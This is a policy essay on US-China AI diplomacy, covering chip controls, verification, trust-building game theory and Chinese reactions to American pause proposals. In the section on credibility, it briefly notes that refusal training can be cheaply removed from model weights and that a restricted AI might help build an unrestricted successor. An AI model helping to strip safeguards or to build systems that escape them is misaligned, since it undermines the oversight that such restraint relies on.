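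The verification methods that are ready now tend to expose the most secrets, while most of those that protect secrets still need research. Some agreements that look impossible today might therefore become acceptable once the technology improves. Washington could pay for much of that research without relaxing any export controls. But Chinese engineers would need to examine the results, because Beijing would not trust an American computer it had never opened.

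### Do export controls make chips easier to count?

Export controls may make verification easier. Scher and Thiergart note that controls keep AI computing in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to let inspectors in. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and that new chips are much easier to track than ones already sold and passed on.

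Controls also give the United States more time to respond if China cheats, as Gan's model shows. Scher and Thiergart even suggest that international cooperation may not be needed, at least for a while, if strong chip controls and very strong security keep the United States ahead.

Smuggling works against all of this. The research firm SemiAnalysis has found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, that would power about a million H100s, within the range of Epoch AI's estimates. But inspectors can't use such a total to locate the chips.

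Even a small error in the count would matter. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5% of chips to go unfound overall. If a joint search missed that share of China's chips, the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s would remain hidden. At the speed assumed earlier, they could together reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in less than a day and complete a run 100 times larger in 11 weeks.

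Export controls also give Chinese chip owners a reason to lie in the declaration that would begin any inspection scheme. A company that admitted smuggling Nvidia chips would be giving Washington evidence against itself and its suppliers. Negotiators could promise an amnesty for all chips declared by a certain date. But an amnesty that covered future smuggling would encourage it, and owners would hide any recently arrived chips that the amnesty excluded.

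Inspecting Chinese chip factories poses a similar difficulty. Inspectors would need to know how many working chips each factory produced. American officials could use the same figures to judge how well their controls on chipmaking tools were working and which tool to restrict next. Export controls therefore create their own version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. China could reasonably demand that inspectors withhold production data from the officials who enforce American controls, or that the United States freeze the controls while inspections last.

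Restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad may slow their AI development, but it may also make their work harder to monitor. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese labs may do more of their training at home now that Washington requires licences for renting large amounts of restricted computing power abroad. American officials could probably obtain records more easily from a cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia than from a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

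### What happened when Washington offered to sell the H200?

Relaxing the controls might reverse these effects, because Chinese firms could buy American chips legally and the sales would leave records. The United States tried this with Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than those it had previously allowed China to buy. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 his administration began considering applications one by one (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

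Few chips arrived at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Buyers needed Chinese import licences as well as American approval, and Beijing was issuing those licences case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the domestic market. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August.

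Sales then increased, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family. This was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

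This experiment was short and messy, and it may have ended more because of Nvidia than because of either government's strategy. Still, it suggests that Beijing will want its own chip industry even after American controls end. The controls probably strengthened that wish, but Beijing still limited imports when Washington offered to sell. Negotiators may be disappointed if they expect easier chip sales to bring Chinese computing power back into a supply chain where it can be counted.

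It also reduces what Washington could get in return for relaxing the controls, because Beijing is unlikely to make large concessions for chips that it is telling its companies not to bring into China. However, James's report suggests that Beijing was willing to let Chinese companies use many more H200s in other countries, and $2.4 billion in one quarter suggests considerable interest in the chips.

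### Should chip controls be part of the bargain?

China has already tried to bring export controls into AI talks. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks to the first official US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

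Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal in which it eases export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He would limit the talks to extreme risks and begin with how to test models for them. He argues that managing these risks is in both countries' interest, so neither should need concessions to discuss them.

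A simple exchange of chips for promises would also be lopsided, because China could abandon a safety commitment in a day, while the United States could not take back the chips it had delivered, which would keep working for years. If ten Chinese companies had each imported 100,000 H200s, China's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have been about 50% larger. Under Gan's assumptions, Chinese AI research would go about 22% faster.

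MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, want to keep export controls out of the talks. The two countries would share their methods for testing models and reducing risks rather than negotiate, and each would adopt whatever measures it found useful for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander also think Washington should not use the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese AI, which is the purpose of export controls. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants to tighten controls to keep the largest possible lead and thinks this would not prevent cooperation on safety.

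Keeping verification talks separate from export controls is practical because, if the two are linked, each new chip rule gives one side an excuse to walk out. Engineers can also compare tests for biological weapons risks without settling chip policy first. But a hedged strategy centers on restraint that one side adopts only because the other does, and MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly rule that out. The talks they propose could lead to an offer of mutual restraint but couldn't include one.

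A verified slowdown would have to cover chips, because inspectors would need to count them. Gan's results suggest that the two countries might also need to freeze their stocks. If they did, Washington could not continue to treat chip sales as a separate commercial matter. This makes McGuire's position awkward, because he wants a safety agreement to place some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI while keeping export controls outside the talks. A security-seeking China that was badly frightened of AI accidents might accept. Otherwise, it is hard to see what China would gain.

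Other advocates see export controls as the reason China would negotiate. They argue that Beijing will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing, and that a country should give up its advantage as part of a treaty, not beforehand. Critics reply that the United States already has plenty of leverage, but that the two countries lack trust. They add that a bigger American lead would make Washington less willing to accept an equal limit on both countries, the kind of deal Beijing is most likely to want.

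Export controls give Washington leverage in talks only if it is prepared to lift them. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to get them removed. Washington could still threaten to tighten them, but it would then have to hold back when China complies, and the threat weakens as China needs fewer American chips. Officials who say that controls both protect an essential lead and will bring China into negotiations need to explain which controls they would give up.

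If every control can be traded away, however, the controls cannot protect a lasting lead. China would also have reason to make trouble so that it could win concessions for stopping, and to treat each new control as an opening offer. It may already see controls this way. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press, describes the licence that Washington required in April 2025 for Nvidia's weaker H20 processor as an important bargaining chip in the tariff dispute.

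Under a hedged strategy, Washington could avoid both problems by deciding in advance which controls are negotiable. Controls on chipmaking tools are poor candidates for a trade because those tools would help China make more chips that foreigners cannot count, and China would keep that ability if the deal failed. Controls on finished chips are better candidates, since Nvidia can record each chip it sells. Controls on the computing power that Chinese companies rent outside China are better still. The data center's owner can measure how much they use, inspectors can visit, and Washington could have the owner cut off access within hours if China broke the agreement. The United States could not withdraw either of the other concessions as quickly as China could withdraw its promise.

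Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach to chips inside China. If inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, Washington could permit harmless uses and forbid dangerous ones, instead of banning sales to whole countries. American companies would earn more, and each sale would add to the chips that inspectors could monitor. The technology for this is not ready, so for now verification would require inspectors on site.

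If the two governments reached an agreement, they might keep export controls but apply them to other countries. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would use controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to stop anyone outside the coalition from building dangerous AI. China would then have a reason to enforce rules it now tries to evade.

China may not want the concessions safest for the United States to offer. Rented computing power that Washington can switch off would leave Chinese companies more dependent on American goodwill, and Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it is trying to reduce that dependence. Beijing would probably prefer the chipmaking tools. It has also just seen an American company stop deliveries that the US government had approved ten months earlier.

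## Why would Beijing believe an offer from a rival that is building a lead?

A lead makes it safer for the United States to offer restraint, because it can resume development while still ahead if China cheats, but more dangerous for China to accept. A simple game based on the political scientist Andrew Kydd's work on how rival governments come to trust each other gives an idea of how large the difference could be.

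### How much trust does each side need?

Suppose two security-seeking governments must each decide whether to hold back on AI. Each gets 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it presses ahead while the other holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the chance that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 3p on average, and pressing ahead is worth 2p + (1 − p). A government should therefore hold back if it is at least 50% confident that its rival will do the same. (An expansionist government would have the 3 and the 2 reversed, and would press ahead whatever it expected.)

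A lead changes each side's payoff for holding back alone. The leader loses little if its rival cheats, so its payoff might rise from 0 to 0.75. The follower falls even further behind, so its payoff might drop to −1. If S is this payoff, the confidence a government needs that its rival will hold back is (1 − S)/(2 − S).

| | Equal rivals | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
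| It presses ahead alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both press ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Confidence it needs | 50% | 20% | 67% |

If each government were 60% confident in the other, the United States would hold back and China would refuse, even though both would prefer a deal. Because Washington considered its offer safe, it might then take China's refusal as proof that China was expansionist, which is the first of the two errors.

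The payoffs are invented, but China does fear being left behind. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) finds that ChatGPT's success made Beijing anxious about losing the technological contest and about threats to its ideology and regime security. A government with both fears could put its payoff from American cheating well below −1. Washington could reduce that loss by giving Beijing earlier warning of cheating. If this brought China's payoff back to 0, the confidence it needed would fall to 50%.

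### Can a first step create trust?

Two governments that trust each other too little for a large deal might start with a smaller one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concludes that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of his model in which each player decides whether to cooperate in a first step, sees what the other did, and decides again in the main deal.

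The size of the first step determines what it proves. Let x be its size relative to the main deal, and let t be the chance, in each government's eyes, that the other is security-seeking. With equal rivals, an expansionist government that fakes restraint in the first step gives up x points, because it either misses a chance to exploit its rival or lets its rival exploit it. In return, it has a chance t of exploiting a trusting rival in the main deal, which is worth 2 points more than a race. Faking therefore doesn't pay if

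x ≥ 2t.

A security-seeking government that holds back gains x if its rival is security-seeking too, and loses x if it isn't. It also has a chance t of reaching the main deal, which is worth 2 points more than a race. It will take the risk if xt + 2t ≥ x(1 − t). When t is below one half, this means

x ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

Between these limits, only a security-seeking government would hold back, so holding back reveals a government's type. The first step has to be 20% to 25% as large as the main deal if t is 10%, and 67% to 200% as large if t is one in three. If the main deal pauses AI for 12 months, and assuming a pause's value grows with its length, the first step would last about two and a half to three months in the first case and at least eight months in the second. The first step has to be larger when there is more trust because faking is more rewarding against a trusting rival. Osgood's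 small concessions might therefore start a process without proving much about either side's aims.

The lead makes it harder for Washington to prove its intentions. With t at one in three and the leader's and follower's payoffs from the table, an expansionist leader now loses half as much by faking, so an American first step would have to be worth 16 months of the pause to prove anything. A security-seeking China would risk no more than eight months. No first step that is the same size for both countries could therefore prove American intentions and still be safe enough for China to join. Washington would have to offer more than it asked of China, or give up some of its protection during the first step so that Chinese cheating would do it real harm.

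In Kydd's model, some first step always works, however little the players trust each other. Yoder and Haynes tested this prediction on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer made each player either benign or hostile, told both players the odds that the other was benign, and paid them up to a dollar in the main round. As Kydd expected, benign pairs cooperated most often after a first step of intermediate size. Larger gestures were also better evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first step was a fifth the size of the main round, and nearly 85% when it was twice the size.

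But reassurance worked much less well than the model predicted. When players had only a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, 60% to 80% of benign pairs still failed to cooperate in the main round, even after first steps of intermediate size. Kydd had argued that initial distrust should not matter, but it mattered a great deal. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for the Politburo, but they had the advantage over it of knowing the exact odds and seeing each other's moves immediately and without error.

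### Promising not to use an advantage

Washington could also offer to limit how it uses AI while continuing to develop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper presents this reassurance as protection for the United States, because Beijing might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war, if it feared that American AI was about to give Washington permanent superiority. It might do so even if such superiority were technically impossible.

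A promise can help even if Beijing doesn't fully believe it. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample others. If Beijing gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would see a 12.5% chance of being trampled. Suppose it also believed that a preventive war would certainly remove the danger and would be a tenth as bad as failing to survive. It would then attack if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 10%. American reassurance that lowered only the last estimate, from 50% to 30%, would reduce the overall chance to 7.5%, so Beijing would wait.

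The promise may not need to last forever. If China expects to catch up, it needs protection only until then. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and they don't claim that use restraint is the best way to avoid one. But they reject the objection that use restraint would be a gift to China, because the United States would give up only the ability to trample its rivals, in exchange for a lower risk of a very destructive war.

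### Why is the promise hard to believe?

A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating it. In 1997, Fearon distinguished sunk costs, which a state bears immediately whatever it does later, from "tying hands", which leaves a state worse off if it breaks a commitment. Patell and Guest add two kinds of cost from later work and ask whether each could make American restraint believable.

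| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | A hostile government would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | A hostile government would pay it too |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge, with damage to its reputation | A dominant country may not care about its reputation |
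| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Chips held in another country | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk costs would not help Beijing tell a restrained United States from an aggressive one. They usually reveal a state's intentions because a hostile state has less reason to pay them, but here it has more. Either kind of government would pay to avoid a preventive attack. An aggressive one would also pay for the chance to dominate its rivals afterwards, so it would match any sum that a restrained one was willing to spend.

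Patell and Guest call the first general difficulty the power shift problem. The United States may become so powerful that any penalty it accepts today would no longer deter it from breaking its promises. A country far ahead of all others might not worry about its reputation, and a deposit that looks enormous now might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing if they thought the country had gained from it.

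The type shift problem is that intentions may change. The officials who make a promise may leave, and those who stay may become more ambitious once domination looks possible. An American president can't guarantee what a successor will want, and the successor may be the one who has to keep the promise. The next president takes office in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's tentative date for AI to do a significant share of the company's research.

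### What could Washington do to make it more credible?

Patell and Guest propose several measures that don't need major technical breakthroughs. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The government could require audits whenever anyone removed these safeguards. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and keep explaining its intentions to Beijing. Such assurances are weak evidence because they are easy to give, but repeating them helps slightly with the type shift problem, since each conversation gives Beijing fresh evidence.

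Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order in secret. The Defense Department protects its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs, and its secretary can restrict reports on some of these programs to a few members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for weapons derived from AI and requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force abroad. The consultation requirement would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no service members and end sooner.

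These measures would mostly delay and embarrass a president who wanted to break the promise. Their visibility would help, but a future Congress could repeal the laws, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. Some measures could even alarm Beijing, since new rules for AI-derived superweapons might suggest that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

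More convincing measures would put something valuable at risk. In Patell and Guest's escrow scheme, the United States would house a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because American companies could still use them, whereas an ordinary deposit has to be returned eventually and then no longer deters an attack. The United States might try to recapture the chips by force, but it would then have to attack two targets at once.

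Escrow addresses the weakness of an American first step in Kydd's game, because the leader would lose a lot by cheating. But it would also require Washington to leave a strategic asset within a foreign government's reach. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and they aren't sure that it should.

The strongest option would be a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make trampling impossible. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that reliably refused to help with it. Developers don't know how to make refusals that reliable, and Beijing would also need proof that there were no secret systems without the safeguard. Even a system that always refused might invent an ordinary technology that the military could use for trampling, or help build a successor without the restriction.

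Patell and Guest recommend combining several of the available measures because none is strong alone. That seems sensible if Beijing is unsure about American aims, but it would probably fail if Beijing were already convinced that Washington would soon have a decisive advantage and meant to use it.

### When do tougher threats weaken an offer?

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) and Pauly (2024) argue that threats need assurances to work. The target has to believe that it will suffer if it refuses and that it will be spared if it complies. Supporters of export controls often see them as pressure that will get China to negotiate, but if these papers are right, Beijing must also believe that it will be spared if it agrees.

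Suppose chip controls do China 10 points of harm and the restraint that Washington wants would do 4. Beijing is sure that the controls will stay if it refuses, and thinks there is a 70% chance that they will stay even if it complies. Complying would then prevent only 3 points of harm on average, less than the 4 that restraint would add, so Beijing refuses. If Washington doubled the severity of the controls, complying would prevent 6 points and Beijing would accept. But tougher controls might also convince Beijing that Washington meant to contain China whatever China did. If Beijing came to think there was an 85% chance that the controls would stay even if it complied, complying would again prevent only 3 points, and Beijing would refuse.

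Whether pressure helps therefore depends on what Beijing infers from it. Patell and Guest cite Cebul and colleagues, who found that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. Washington could build that reputation by relaxing a control on schedule after China meets a condition, even a minor one.

### Can hedging make signals clearer?

A hedged strategy sends two messages, and Beijing may give more weight to the lead than to the offer. Yoder and Haynes report that Yoder's 2019 work and other recent signalling models extended Kydd's argument to rivals whose relative power is changing. A hostile state that is gaining power has a reason to behave well until it is stronger, but credible reassurance is still possible in these models.

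In the two-round game, hedging could help by making Chinese gestures easier for Washington to interpret. Suppose equal rivals start with t at one in three, and the United States responds to a Chinese first step with only half of the main deal, keeping other protections in place. An expansionist China then has half as much to gain from faking, so the smallest first step that would expose it falls from eight months to four. However, a security-seeking China also gets only half the benefit of a full deal.

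Haynes's model in *A Question of Costliness* is less encouraging. In it, states that care less about the distant future sometimes start to hedge, which makes it harder for a benign state to signal its intentions. This matters for AI because governments that expect self-improving systems soon may think they have little time left to benefit from a good reputation. But Haynes also finds that uncertainty about more than one thing can make cooperation possible in more situations.

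In Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty*, whether an action counts as cooperative depends on what the other side wants, whereas most models assume that everyone can recognise cooperation. The paper finds that two sides have more reason to behave honestly when both are uncertain about each other's preferences, because a state that does not know what would please its rival will have trouble faking cooperation. In *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance* (2020), Yoder and Haynes argue that misplaced suspicion might in that case be fairly easy to overcome.

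Anthropic's limited release of Mythos shows how people can interpret the same action differently. American supporters saw a company holding back a dangerous model. An essay in China-US Focus described the decision as a step toward American technological hegemony, because the American and British governments and Anthropic's partners got access. Chinese officials have asked why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

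Haynes and Yoder's result creates a small problem for standing offers. If Washington publishes exactly what it would count as restraint, an expansionist China knows what to imitate. Beijing could not accept vague terms, so Washington has to be specific, but it could also watch how China behaves on matters the offer does not mention.

### How do Chinese officials and scholars read the offers?

Many Chinese commentators think that American calls to slow down are meant to protect an American lead. They made this argument most forcefully after Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for both global pacing and continued chip restrictions. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global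 Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

Commercial motives are another common explanation. In ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, who works at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from Chinese open-source models. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had complained that Anthropic was advising Washington on how to contain China's AI sector, which the article considered outside a technology company's business.

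Five researchers at Fudan University give a more substantive analysis of Anthropic's June pause offer. They find Anthropic's own commitment vague and note that the company released two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after making it. They think a pause would raise barriers to new competitors and so prolong Anthropic's advantage.

The Fudan paper also raises concerns about Anthropic's work for the American government. It cites a Financial Times report that the company sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let its models conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons, but the paper objects that these limits mainly protect people in the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why Beijing should trust a company that helps plan cyberattacks to sponsor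 a pause.

Patell and Guest cite research suggesting that some Chinese readers don't separate an American company's offer from its government's as clearly as American readers may. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The US government gave Chinese readers another reason to connect companies with the state in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not an American national, eight days after the company made its offer.

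### The two principles

The closest thing to official Chinese terms is a 30 August post by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg reports that the account often signals official thinking. The post, published before AI talks planned for September, set out two principles for talks and attacked Anthropic for overreach and surveillance.

The first was that all participants should jointly distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was that the United States should show that its safety rules also bind its own companies. It would have to investigate firms such as Anthropic, make them disclose how they identify users, and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. According to the post, the "control" Washington proposes would make China accept an order partly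 defined by American companies.

The second principle may be easier to satisfy than it sounds. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already meets most of the post's demands. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. The federal government has restricted the release of American models, while its framework for reviewing new models exempts Chinese open models. On that evidence, American rules currently burden American companies more than Chinese ones.

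However, the Trump administration has kept the framework secret, so Beijing can't check how strictly it applies. Washington would give up little by publishing it, and doing so would answer one of China's two stated objections. It would not prove much about American intentions, since an aggressive government could do the same, but it would show whether Beijing was willing to move on to the next question.

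The first principle is harder to meet because the two governments disagree about where competition ends. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) summarises Treasury Secretary Bessent's position as "Leadership Enables Dialogue". In May he said that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead, and that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance. This reassured an American audience that the United States would lose nothing by talking, but it suggested to a Chinese audience that the lead was not up for discussion.

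The same authors describe chips as the most consequential and "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. Singer and other American analysts want to keep chips out of those talks. Many Americans are therefore least willing to send the signal that these Chinese scholars would find most informative. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power.

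### Is there an opening?

Chinese opinion is more varied than the response to Amodei suggests. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several views from around the time of the May summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks each country makes both less secure by seeking security through technological advantage. She supports cooperation on cyberattacks, loss of control and crisis communication, as long as it is reciprocal. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington wrote alone.

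Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead an effective response. The AI scientist Yi Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records.

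None of these scholars proposes that China slow down in exchange for an American slowdown. Their work shows that Chinese experts take some of the same dangers seriously, which would make a security-seeking response possible, but it doesn't establish what the leadership would accept.

Chinese readers may also encounter the argument for safety separately from the argument for an American lead. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese coverage of four Western essays in which US-China competition was a central theme. Only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned that competition, and for Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", the figure was 18%. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Editors may have been avoiding trouble with censors, but some readers have therefore read the warnings about AI without the passages that treat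 their government as the threat.

A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, gave a less guarded view in a personal blog post that went viral in September. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu expected AI to match his own skills within a year and felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would continue if he stopped. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu can't speak for Beijing, but he had less reason than a government spokesman to exaggerate his distrust as a negotiating tactic. His reasoning also closely resembles what American lab employees wrote in July.

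China's official complaints are poor evidence of whether it seeks security or expansion. A security-seeking government would object to a plan that kept it permanently behind, and an expansionist one would find the same objection useful. The complaints are also partly correct, because Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead and equal delays would preserve it.

A shared capability limit would erase the lead, so Beijing could not dismiss the offer as an attempt to freeze the gap. Washington would therefore learn more from a refusal than from a refusal of equal delays. It would learn less from acceptance, because an expansionist China might agree in order to close the gap and then cheat.

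## What happened when Washington pursued talks and chip controls together?

Since 2021 the United States has repeatedly asked China to cooperate on shared dangers while putting pressure on it elsewhere. China has suspended talks twice, both times over Taiwan. It has responded to new chip controls with protests and trade measures but has kept talking. However, the AI talks have required very little of either country so far, and a demanding agreement on the pace of AI development might not be as durable.

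### Climate, Taiwan and the first chip controls

The Biden administration first tried to keep cooperation on climate change separate from its disputes with China. John Kerry, its climate envoy, called climate "a critical standalone issue" in January 2021. When he visited Tianjin that September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi warned him that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis for long if the rest of the relationship was a desert.

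Despite Wang's warning, the two countries issued a joint climate declaration ten weeks later at the UN conference in Glasgow. But after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drug trafficking. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and nonproliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round of those talks, in November 2023.

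The United States and China agreed to more talks after each of two rounds of chip controls. Washington announced its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, and five weeks later Biden and Xi met in Bali and agreed to resume climate talks. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023. A month later, the two leaders met in California, where they restored military contacts and cooperation against drug trafficking and agreed to hold talks on AI.

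The suspensions still show a risk for any pacing agreement. Cooperation on drugs stopped for 15 months. In Gan's main example, a rival that cheats during a joint pause needs at most 12 months to catch up, so a 15-month break in inspections would outlast the time available to respond. The agreement would have to keep inspections going during other disputes. Washington would also have to treat a suspension as a breach, even if Beijing's reason had nothing to do with AI.

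China chose to suspend talks on climate change and fentanyl. Both have little to do with Taiwan, but Washington wanted Beijing's help with them. If Beijing thinks AI safety talks matter more to Washington than to itself, it may be tempted to suspend those too.

### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how differently the two sides approached the meeting. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised discussion of safety and misuse. The Chinese side, led by the foreign ministry's North American department, seemed to regard the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the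 Chinese complained about chip controls. They did not issue a joint statement or agree on any project.

Accounts of what went wrong differ. MacCarthy and Schonander, like Singer, blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that neither delegation came from an institution with both technical skill and authority over frontier models, and that this was the main reason the channel did not survive the change of American administration. If that is right, weak staffing did more harm to the Geneva talks than chip controls did.

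In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by mid-2026. The leaders agreed to it even though China had suspended arms control talks between officials four months earlier.

MacCarthy and Schonander read the Lima statement as parallel restraint. Neither government made its policy depend on the other's, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. In game-theory terms, each side preferred restraint regardless of what the other did, so neither needed inspectors or a threat of retaliation. Restraint on the pace of AI development is harder because a government that would gladly slow down alongside its rival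 may still be afraid to slow down alone. The Lima statement is therefore a good model for promises that each side would keep anyway, but gives little guidance on how to get both sides to slow down together.

Just over two weeks after the Lima meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

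### From the Beijing summit to the Washington summit

At first, the Trump administration showed little interest in reviving safety talks, and its dealings with China over AI centred on chips. But in May 2026, a month after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. China announced the agreement on 19 May, but the White House issued no matching statement. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to put in place while the two countries were competing.

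Bessent described the plan more definitely, as a protocol for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. He told CNBC that it would contain American best practices and values, and that Washington would then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This was an unpromising way to present a joint project to Beijing, where even scholars who favour cooperation object to rules that Washington writes alone.

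New American restrictions followed within weeks. On 4 June, China's commerce ministry protested against a US move to close loopholes in the chip controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). China took stronger action in August, in response to American curbs on its telecoms companies, drones, routers and other products. It tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and barred six US entities from dealings in China for supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang. It took no action against the planned AI talks. The ministry called the measures "overall restrained" and said they reflected a wish to keep economic relations stable, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

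The American position hardened in September, at least in public. Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026)). Trump argued that a slowdown would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent* (2026)). That month, China's foreign ministry also rejected the American companies' calls to slow down (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop* (2026)).

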